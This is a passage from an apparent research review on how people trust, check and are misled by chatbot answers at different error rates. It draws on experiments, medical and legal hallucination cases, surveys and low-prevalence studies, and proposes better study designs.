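| What Theta's answer included | Accuracy at a 50% error rate | At 25% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer only | 44.5% | 55.9% | 62.7% |
| explanation | 47.7% | 63.0% | 72.1% |
| sources | 52.6% | 63.0% | 69.2% |
| explanation and sources | 51.5% | 65.7% | 74.2% |

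At the experiment's error rate of 50%, people did best with sources alone, though only by about one point. At 10%, they would do best with both sources and an explanation, and an explanation alone would be better than sources alone. Adding an explanation to the sources would help at error rates below about 43%. Kim and colleagues note that leaving out explanations could lower overall accuracy when a model is much more accurate than its users.

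Highlighting in the LSAT task has the same problem. It reduced the use of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14. If advice were wrong in only 10% of the cases where it differed from someone's first answer, then for every 100 such cases, highlighting would prevent about 1.8 mistaken switches and 12.6 good ones. It would be worth using only if following wrong advice did at least seven times as much harm as ignoring right advice, which could be true of drug dosages but probably not of trivia questions.

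At a lower error rate, warmth could go from neutral to helpful. If it raises users' agreement with right and wrong answers by similar amounts, the benefit and harm roughly cancel at a 50% error rate, but the benefit is larger when most answers are right. Frequent copying would also be less worrying, because pasting a paragraph from a model that is nearly always right may be a sensible way to save time.

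Contradictions might become less useful as a sign of error when errors are rarer. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in a quarter of the explanations for wrong answers and none of those for right answers. If 2% of explanations for right answers had instead contained one, about 93% of contradictory explanations would support wrong answers at a 50% error rate. At a 2% error rate, only about 20% would, so a user who rejected every answer with a contradiction would usually be rejecting a correct one.

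These calculations assume people would not change how they treat answers. That is reasonable for an experiment with eight questions and no feedback, since participants would have little chance to learn the error rate. But regular users can learn that a chatbot is usually right, and may then stop checking its answers or start ignoring its warnings.

A lower error rate would undermine the disclaimer in the LSAT task more through this change in behavior than through the arithmetic. People who saw the disclaimer followed right advice at least as often as people who didn't see it, so fewer errors alone would not make it harmful. But half of the disclaimers in that task accompanied wrong advice, while at a 2% error rate only one in 50 would. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore such a message, which is known as alarm fatigue, and suggest showing it only when errors are especially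 likely.

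## Studies of unaltered models and records of real use

Some researchers give people an unaltered model instead of setting an error rate. This is closer to ordinary use, but the researchers cannot control which answers are wrong, so it is harder to tell why people do well or badly.

### Medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of common medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

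One group consulted GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+, all released in 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full scenarios on their own, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time.

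The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose the right action.

The correct answers disappeared in two stages:

| | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 91–99% |
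| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer | under 35% |

Missing information probably explains much of the first drop. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message in 16 of them left out important details. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

The second drop came from participants' choices among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the lists. Choosing at random from the suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants did only slightly better than chance.

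The 34.0% is a share of suggested conditions, so it is not comparable with the 94.9%, which is a share of responses.

The models also gave contradictory advice. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. But eliminating the models' false statements would have solved only part of the problem, because a patient who omits a symptom or ignores a correct suggestion can make the wrong decision even if the model doesn't hallucinate.

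Newer models may ask better questions, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more carefully. Testing this requires real people rather than simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and its results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

### Choosing a car

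Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, had more control over where errors appeared. They asked 90 Americans to choose an SUV for a delivery business from each of five pairs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Participants used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5.

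The tool was usually right about the first four pairs. The researchers included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the fifth pair because GPT-3.5 tended to get its cargo space wrong. It often gave the space with the back seats up rather than folded down, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller of the two.

| | Ordinary search | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice, first four pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
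| Right choice, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

On the fifth pair, 27 of the 51 people with the GPT-3.5 tool chose the wrong vehicle, and all 27 had received a wrong answer. Nobody who saw the unusually small cargo figure looked it up again. Tool users rated their results as no less reliable than search users rated theirs, which suggests they had not noticed the error.

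In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, the published version of the study, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) report that the experiments took place in spring 2023 and that the tool always gave the same response to the same query. Whether someone saw the error therefore depended on how they worded the question. Most of the people who asked once and got a wrong answer had pasted in the task instructions, while those who asked once and got a right answer had reworded them. People who paste instructions may also be less careful in other ways, so comparing these two groups would not isolate the effect of the error. The comparison with ordinary search is sounder because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two tools.

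The researchers picked a vehicle that they knew would cause trouble, so the 47% figure does not estimate how often car buyers make mistakes. On the other four pairs, the tool saved time with no detectable loss of accuracy.

In a second experiment, 120 people used a tool built on the older GPT-3. For some of them, the tool highlighted measurements in red if the model had given those measurements a probability of 50% or less. On the pair that was hard for the model, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also marked more likely measurements in green. Accuracy on the two easier pairs was similar with and without highlighting.

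Highlighting worked better here than in Bo and colleagues' study with law school questions, where it made people follow less of both correct and incorrect advice. The car shoppers could also ask again, which worked because the researchers had given the model correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard pair. An ordinary chatbot could repeat its mistake.

Spatharioti and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that found a similar pattern among management consultants. Using a language model made the consultants more productive on some tasks but less accurate on tasks that such models were known to do badly.

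Checking less does little harm when the model is good at the task. NIM, a German market research institute, describes a study in which 1,503 Americans used either ChatGPT or Google to choose a smartphone or a theme park, while a custom browser recorded the websites they visited. Yazan and colleagues summarize what is evidently the same study, by Kaiser and colleagues (2025). They report that ChatGPT users visited fewer other websites but did not make worse choices.

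### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, lists such decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that most entries involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

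An entry usually means that a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, though Charlotin also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The court did not necessarily punish anyone. Of the 587 US entries that Vaquill counted as involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction.

These cases prove that false citations get past professional checks, and some show how. In a New York trademark case described in Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited in one document did not exist. The lawyer had AI review the document three times but never checked the citations himself. He submitted more false citations after the court challenged him, and the judge eventually entered judgment against his client.

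In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing people before it for two years. Her submissions cited nonexistent cases, made-up paragraphs attributed to real judgments, and real cases that contradicted her argument. The court concluded that she had not checked some references at all, according to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over 'numerous' errors in submissions* (2026). A quick search of the court's own database would have revealed many of the errors.

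Judges have also issued orders containing hallucinations. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order from a federal court in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented legislative text and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the court issued the draft by mistake. An appeals court removed the judge from the case in October 2026.

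In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The case shows that customers may act on a chatbot's error before they find the correct page.

### The missing denominator

The number of court cases has grown quickly. Vaquill counted four US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. These counts do not show that models or lawyers are making errors more often, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI.

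The number of recorded cases is roughly the product of four quantities:

AI-assisted filings × share with an invented citation × share of those that the filer misses × share of the remainder that a court discusses and the database includes

A change in any of the four changes the total. The following numbers are made up, but they show how recorded cases could double even as the model's error rate halves:

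| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 2,000 (2%) | 4,000 (1%) |
| Errors left if filers catch 90% | 200 | 400 |
| Recorded cases if half of these come to light | 100 | 200 |

Conversely, if judges stopped remarking on false citations because they had become routine, the database would grow more slowly while the problem got worse.

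Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. In the US entries, people representing themselves outnumber lawyers by 885 to 587, but we cannot infer from this which group makes more errors per filing. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed, suspected and disputed British incidents. About 64% involve people without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers, but Lee warns that these figures cannot be used to compare error rates.

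The records also can't be used to rank chatbots. Only 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but that could simply reflect how many people use them. Roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, so the records do at least show that lawyers who buy a specialist tool still need to check its output.

The records are also more likely to include errors that are easy to prove, such as citing a nonexistent case, than errors such as citing a real case that does not support the argument. Hicks notes that AI can also weaken an argument by conceding a point unnecessarily, which looks like ordinary legal writing. As models invent fewer sources, a larger share of their errors may therefore go unrecorded.

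Researchers could estimate what share of all court filings cite nonexistent cases by checking a random sample. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, has a tool that can compare every citation in a document with the more than 18 million in its collection. Researchers would have to check by hand any citations the tool could not find. They would still not know which filings AI had helped to write, or how many errors the filers had already removed.

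### Asking chatbots the same questions every day

Testers who choose the questions they put to public chatbots know the total number of answers, so they can calculate an error rate. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff graded repeated responses to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

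The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main misinformation associated with the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current, and they stated rules that apply in one part of the UK as though they applied throughout the UK. These answers could mislead someone about their rights.

Repeating questions daily can reveal errors that a single test would miss. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. However, the test covered only 22 different questions, each repeated 70 times, and the results describe how the chatbots handled those questions. Estimating an error rate for ordinary use would require questions chosen in proportion to how often people ask them. The test also had no users, so it cannot measure whether anyone believed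 or checked the wrong answers.

### What people say they do

Surveys can reach ordinary users, but they depend on what people notice and remember. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. The survey included open questions about their experience with ChatGPT. Five people had never used a language model, so the main results cover the other 187.

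About 68% of survey respondents said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. The last two groups may include people who saw hallucinations without recognizing them. In the car experiment, for example, people who had just acted on a wrong answer still rated the tool as reliable. Researchers therefore cannot use a survey to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong, and a model with subtle errors could get fewer complaints than one with fewer but more obvious errors.

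After learning about hallucinations, nearly half of the participants said their trust in ChatGPT had not changed, 20% reported a small drop, and 31% reported a large one. About 11% said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation, for example when studying, working or making an important decision. The survey affected some answers because it showed people an example of a hallucination. One participant wrote that it made them feel insecure about every answer AI had ever given them.

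Of the participants, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. The share who always check is probably lower than 38%, because some participants who said they always checked also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding by Joko and colleagues (2025) that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking, so checking everything would take a lot of work.

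People in other surveys reported checking AI output less. Ryser and colleagues cite a KPMG and University of Melbourne survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and an EY survey in which only 27% of people in Germany said they regularly checked it. Differences in samples and questions could account for much of the gap. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, email and LinkedIn, and 82% of their participants already knew about hallucinations.

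In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) asked 193 people to rate chatbots after trying to provoke hallucinations. On a scale from −1 to +1, participants gave the chatbots 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.18 for how easily they could verify sources. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true, so the ratings show only how reliable participants thought the chatbots were.

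Ryser and colleagues cite *What large language models know and what people think they know*, by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), as evidence that coherent language and a confident tone lead users to overestimate a model's reliability. One participant in the medical experiment justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Records of behavior would be more useful than self-reports for measuring how often people check AI answers. In the browser logs from Yazan and colleagues' experiment, about a third of participants never looked beyond AI tools, while 11% of respondents to Ryser and colleagues' survey said they never verified answers. But half the chatbot's answers in the experiment were wrong by design, and participants may have cared less about the assigned questions than about their own.

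As Blanchard and colleagues note, studies that directly observe skepticism, checking and reliance in real settings remain rare. Chat logs alone would not show when someone checks an answer in a book, asks a colleague or opens another website. In a better study, researchers would record users' conversations and browsing, with their consent, and have experts grade a random sample of the answers. They could then calculate what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers people checked when they had chosen the questions themselves.

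## What experiments with set error rates can show about deployed systems

When an experimenter randomly assigns people to different error rates, any difference in their later behavior that is too large to be due to chance is caused by the errors. Researchers cannot draw this conclusion from records of real use, because people who receive more wrong answers have probably also asked harder questions. For the same reason, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, simulated an image-recognition algorithm instead of using a real one, whose errors might have been concentrated in certain kinds of image.

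Random assignment identifies only averages, however. Suppose 70% of people rely on a tool after seeing few errors and 50% do so after seeing many. The errors may have put off 20% of people and changed nobody else, or they may have put off 50% and won over another 30%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) makes this point about a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI. AI tools slowed experienced programmers on average in that trial, but the data are consistent with the tools having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

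### The same user at a lower error rate

Most of the experiments set error rates of 10% to 50%, while Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 7% of its answers wrong even on the hard test from Artificial Analysis.

Suppose a user doubts 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. At an error rate of 50%, 100 answers include 50 wrong ones. The user doubts 30 of those and five right answers, so 30 of the 35 doubts, or 86%, are justified, and 20 errors get through. At 4%, the user doubts 2.4 wrong answers and 9.6 right ones. Only 20% of the doubts are now justified, and 1.6 errors get through. For an error rate r, the share of doubted answers that are wrong is

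0.6r / (0.6r + 0.1(1 − r))

| Error rate | Wrong answers doubted, per 100 answers | Right answers doubted, per 100 answers | Share of doubts that are justified | Errors that get through, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 5 | 86% | 20 |
| 10% | 6 | 9 | 40% | 4 |
| 4% | 2.4 | 9.6 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 9.9 | 6% | 0.4 |

The user is equally good at spotting errors in every row, but each check is less likely to reveal an error as errors become rarer. If checking a doubted answer takes two minutes and always shows whether it is correct, finding one error takes on average a little over two minutes at a 50% error rate and ten minutes at 4%. A user who notices how often checks reveal no error has good reason to check less often.

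### Do people miss rare errors?

The table assumes that vigilance stays constant. Research on visual search suggests that it may not, because people who look for weapons in luggage or tumors in scans miss a larger share of them when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change detectably. In individual experiments, making targets rarer has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40%. The average effect across the combined studies may be somewhat inflated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

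In signal detection theory, this is a change in response bias while sensitivity stays the same. The user in the table has a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5. If that user becomes half a unit more reluctant to doubt answers, with the same sensitivity, they will doubt about 40% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones. At a 4% error rate, they will then miss 2.4 errors per 100 answers instead of 1.6. The half unit is illustrative, but it shows that a moderate loss of vigilance cancels only part of the benefit of a better model.

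A complete loss of vigilance could cancel much more of the benefit of a lower error rate. A user who doubts nothing accepts four errors per 100 answers at a 4% error rate, as many as the vigilant user accepts at 10%. If users stop doubting a model's answers, its developer could therefore cut errors by more than half without reducing the number that mislead people.

Lijo shows that this can happen even if users behave rationally. In this model, an output contains an error with probability q, and someone who checks it for V minutes still misses the error with probability e^(−V/k), where k is the average number of minutes it takes to find one. Repairing an error costs R minutes and missing one costs c minutes later on. A user who wants to minimise total time should go on checking until

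q × e^(−V/k) = k/(c − R)

The left side is the share of outputs with an error the user has missed. The right side does not contain q, so this share does not depend on the model's error rate, unless errors are so rare that checking is not worth starting. If k is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, the share is 0.85%. The user should check for about 20 minutes at an error rate of 50% and about 8 minutes at 4%, so the better model saves time but does not make the finished work more accurate.

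This requires the user to know the error rate and to choose the checking time in advance. Under other assumptions about how quickly people find errors, the share is no longer constant. Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer checked more when the stated error rate was higher, though it tended to check everything or nothing. When the stated rate was a tenth of the true rate, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of documents, compared with none when the stated rate was correct.

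Limited evidence suggests that people who review an AI system's output catch a smaller share of its errors when the system is more accurate. Matzen and colleagues asked 208 people to look for a T among similar-looking Ls, with help from a mock algorithm that was right between 50% and 95% of the time. The algorithm drew a box around any T it had supposedly found, but sometimes the box contained an L, which was easy to see. People caught nearly all of these errors when the algorithm was right half the time, but significantly fewer when it was right 95% of the time. However, each person in the 95% group saw only two such errors. A larger experiment that varied accuracy from 70% to 90% found only a non-significant decline.

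The best evidence from a workplace comes from cancer screening rather than from work with AI. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancers remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. When six of the same radiologists later read all 100 added cases in a laboratory session, they missed 12% of the cancers.

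The hospital and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. But motivation is unlikely to explain the radiologists' worse performance in the hospital, since they would presumably try harder when they thought the patients were real. Testing them only at 50% prevalence would have greatly overestimated how well they did at work.

Chatbot users may respond differently. A tumor leaves some trace in the image, but a false birthday looks just like a true one, so users can recognise it only if they know something else about the person. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to lapses of attention. A timely prompt might help a chatbot user who misses errors for the same reason, but would do less for one who has decided that checking is not worth the time.

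Feedback may matter even more. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people include more borderline cases in a category as it becomes rarer. Chatbot users seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate how complacent they will become. A lower error rate will therefore probably reduce how many errors mislead people, but by less than the table suggests.

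### Where the errors fall

An average error rate hides large differences between questions. A system with a 4% error rate could be wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and on 31% of obscure ones. If the user in the table treats both kinds of question alike, 73% of their doubts about obscure answers are justified, but only 6% of their doubts about the others. Someone who recognised the obscure questions and checked only those would check a tenth of the answers, which contain 78% of the errors.

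An experimenter who places errors at random removes this opportunity, and so probably underestimates what a knowledgeable user can do. The experimenter may overestimate what other users can do, because people know least about obscure subjects and are unlikely to notice wrong answers about them. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up to the diagram experiment in which some participants see randomly distributed errors. They expect the lack of a clear pattern to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do. Researchers could also give hard questions a higher error rate, as in real use, and still assign right and wrong versions of each answer at random.

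Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. *EduPanel*, a 2026 study of an AI system that scores teaching videos, mixed wrong scores with the system's correct ones and asked experts whether they agreed. The experts rejected 29% of planted scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four, along with 10% of the correct scores. They also rarely revised their own ratings, even when they seemed to have recognised a problem. Experiments with crude errors will therefore tend to overstate how many errors people catch, and may reveal little about what people do after catching one.

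A chatbot can mislead by leaving something out as well as by stating something false. Most experimenters plant false statements, and experiments that plant nothing else could miss an important part of the problem. In the experiment with the Ts, people found fewer than 70% of the targets that the algorithm failed to mark, and did worse than people who had no algorithm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a similar result with ten breast-screening readers in Britain. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that an AI system had missed was 71% without the system and 39% with it. That study used few readers and a set of cases chosen to include many errors.

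### Months of use and undiscovered errors

Most of the experiments last less than an hour. Participants are probably more alert than someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year, so the experiments likely overstate everyday users' vigilance. The short sessions also give participants no time to learn a model's weaknesses, which biases the results in the opposite direction.

Some effects of using AI, such as a loss of skill, may take months to appear, so an experiment with a single session would miss them. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the system, they found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study had no control group,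 so differences in patients or season could explain some of the drop.

Experiments that show participants the right answers teach them the error rate faster than ordinary use does, so their results tend to overstate how well users adjust to it. Jones and colleagues found that people may confuse very different error rates when they get no feedback. In an experiment by Matzen and colleagues that gave no feedback, only 68 of the 208 participants picked the algorithm's actual accuracy from a list, even though the images were simple. In ordinary use, an error that nobody discovers looks like a correct answer and may increase trust.

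An experiment that withheld all feedback would be unrealistic, because users do discover some errors. A more realistic experiment would reveal an error only to participants who checked the answer, or a few days later, when a user might have noticed the consequences.

### Stakes, choice and new models

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their oversight of AI to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. Most experiments offer only small payments, so their results probably understate how much people check important answers. They may overstate how much people check answers to idle questions, which nobody pays them to get right.

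Higher stakes do not guarantee that people will catch rare errors. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding some targets more than others helped people detect rare ones, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward. The radiologists missed more cancers in what they believed were real patients, and lawyers have filed invented citations at the risk of their careers.

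Participants in most experiments also answer questions that someone else chose, and many must judge whether an answer is accurate. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people in cooperative conversations seldom do this without a prompt. Real users are usually trying to finish a task, so these experiments may overstate how much they doubt a chatbot's answers. But real users also know more about their own problems than participants know about assigned ones, and they can decide not to ask a chatbot, so the experiments could overstate or understate doubt overall.

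Experimenters can leave some of these choices to participants and still assign errors at random. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they liked. For half of the physicians, the model's suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group reasoned less accurately than the other, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training. A trial with natural tasks would let participants bring their own questions, but the experimenter would then have to write a convincing wrong answer to each one on the spot.

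Finally, an experiment tests one system, but developers replace deployed models every few months. Queen and Zou found that 22 of 50 well-known findings about language models no longer held. Findings about people may last longer, but people's habits can lag behind the models. Someone who learned to use chatbots in 2023 may now doubt them too much, while someone used to a recent model may trust a weaker one too readily.

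In Lijo's model of checking, users lose more time by overestimating a language model's reliability than by underestimating it. Suppose again that finding an error takes five minutes on average, and that errors are common enough for both kinds of user to check. Users who believe the model is ten times less reliable than it is waste about 7 minutes per task. Those who believe it is ten times more reliable than it is lose about 34 minutes, including later repairs. By this measure, an update that makes a model worse at something without users noticing is more dangerous than one that improves it faster than they notice.

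### Which conclusions transfer

Applying an experiment's numbers directly to practice can be misleading, as research on mammography shows. In an experiment described by Sánchez, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main part, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

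In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Cancers discovered between screenings were no more common with AI support. This is compatible with the experiment's finding that a wrong suggestion can mislead even an expert, because the trial measured the net effect of a particular system whose suggestions were usually helpful.

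Findings that a mechanism exists transfer well to deployed systems. So do findings about the direction of most effects, such as the finding that people rely less on a tool after they see it make more errors. But the direction of an effect is less likely to transfer if it depends on feedback, as the low-prevalence effect may.

Comparisons between interface designs also transfer fairly well if researchers report the effects on right and wrong answers separately. For example, sources may well still help people tell right answers from wrong ones better than explanations do when the model is more accurate, even if the designs rank differently by overall accuracy.

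Researchers must make assumptions to apply the size of an experimental effect to a deployed system. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, four additional errors in ten demonstrations lowered bids by six cents. Predicting how users of a commercial tool would respond requires assuming that they notice its errors as clearly as the participants did, and that their existing opinion of the tool is no firmer than the participants' was. Researchers can make such assumptions visible by reporting a range. At a 4% error rate, for example, 1.6 errors per 100 answers go uncaught if users stay vigilant and four if they do not.

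An experiment with a set error rate cannot show how often deployed users are misled. That frequency is

error rate in the answers users receive × share of those errors they accept

If half of the answers in an experiment are wrong and participants accept 40% of those, then 20% of all answers mislead them. This figure describes only the experiment, because the experimenter chose the error rate and the acceptance rate may change with it. The figure also leaves out bad decisions that do not come from false answers, such as when people in Bean and colleagues' study passed over a correct diagnosis.

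### Designs that narrow the gap

Researchers could improve these experiments by testing several error rates, including low ones. Low rates normally require very large samples, but researchers could avoid this by showing each group 30 answers with no errors, one error or several, and then giving everyone the same wrong answer. The share of each group that accepted it would show how the earlier answers had affected vigilance, and about 385 people per group would be enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points. Only the first such answer would give a clean result, because seeing it changes the error rate that participants have experienced.

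The wrong answers in these experiments should be errors that a model made on its own. Researchers could draw a random sample of real users' questions, with permission, run them through a current model and have experts mark the answers. Sampling questions in proportion to how often people ask them would preserve the tendency for errors to occur more often on obscure subjects. Repeating this process with each major model would show which results had gone out of date.

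Sessions spread over several weeks would show whether people check less as they get used to a tool. Researchers should record the checking rather than ask about it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative US sample of 1,503 people. Many said they checked AI output, but a survey cannot show which answers they checked. Yazan and colleagues solved part of this problem with a browser extension. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring skepticism, attempted checks, successful checks and reliance separately. No single behavior can replace these measures, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* described staying active in a conversation without thinking about its content.

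Researchers could also plant known errors in real work, much as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Airport security services already do something similar with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and reveals that it was a test as soon as the screener spots it.

Such tests can change the behavior they measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for rare targets and added test images with feedback to some blocks. The students then found more of the targets in the ordinary images. Later experiments suggest that test images work by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly help people find targets resembling the test ones. Planted errors could therefore keep employees alert, but would make them look more vigilant than they are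 without the tests. A company could plant errors for staff who have agreed to it and correct each one at once. Planting errors in a public chatbot would be hard to justify, because a user might leave before seeing the correction.

Developers of public chatbots can run experiments without planting falsehoods, by randomly varying features such as whether sources appear next to an answer. They could also vary how sure a model must be before it answers, which would change its error rate. Comparing an old model with a new one is less informative, because the two will also differ in speed and style. If a change is an improvement, the developer can give it to a random half of users first, so nobody gets a worse product than before.

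Lijo recommends measuring the effect with blind audits, in which independent experts examine the finished work without knowing which group it came from. The experts would need to examine about 2,900 pieces of work from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.6 errors per 100 pieces to 0.8. If one version saves 18 minutes per task but leaves three more errors per 100 tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to correct.

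That number is far more than most laboratories could manage, but it is small for a product with millions of users. Access is the harder problem, because a developer can see the conversation but usually not the email, purchase or court filing that follows. Auditing the finished work would require a group of users who agree to share it.
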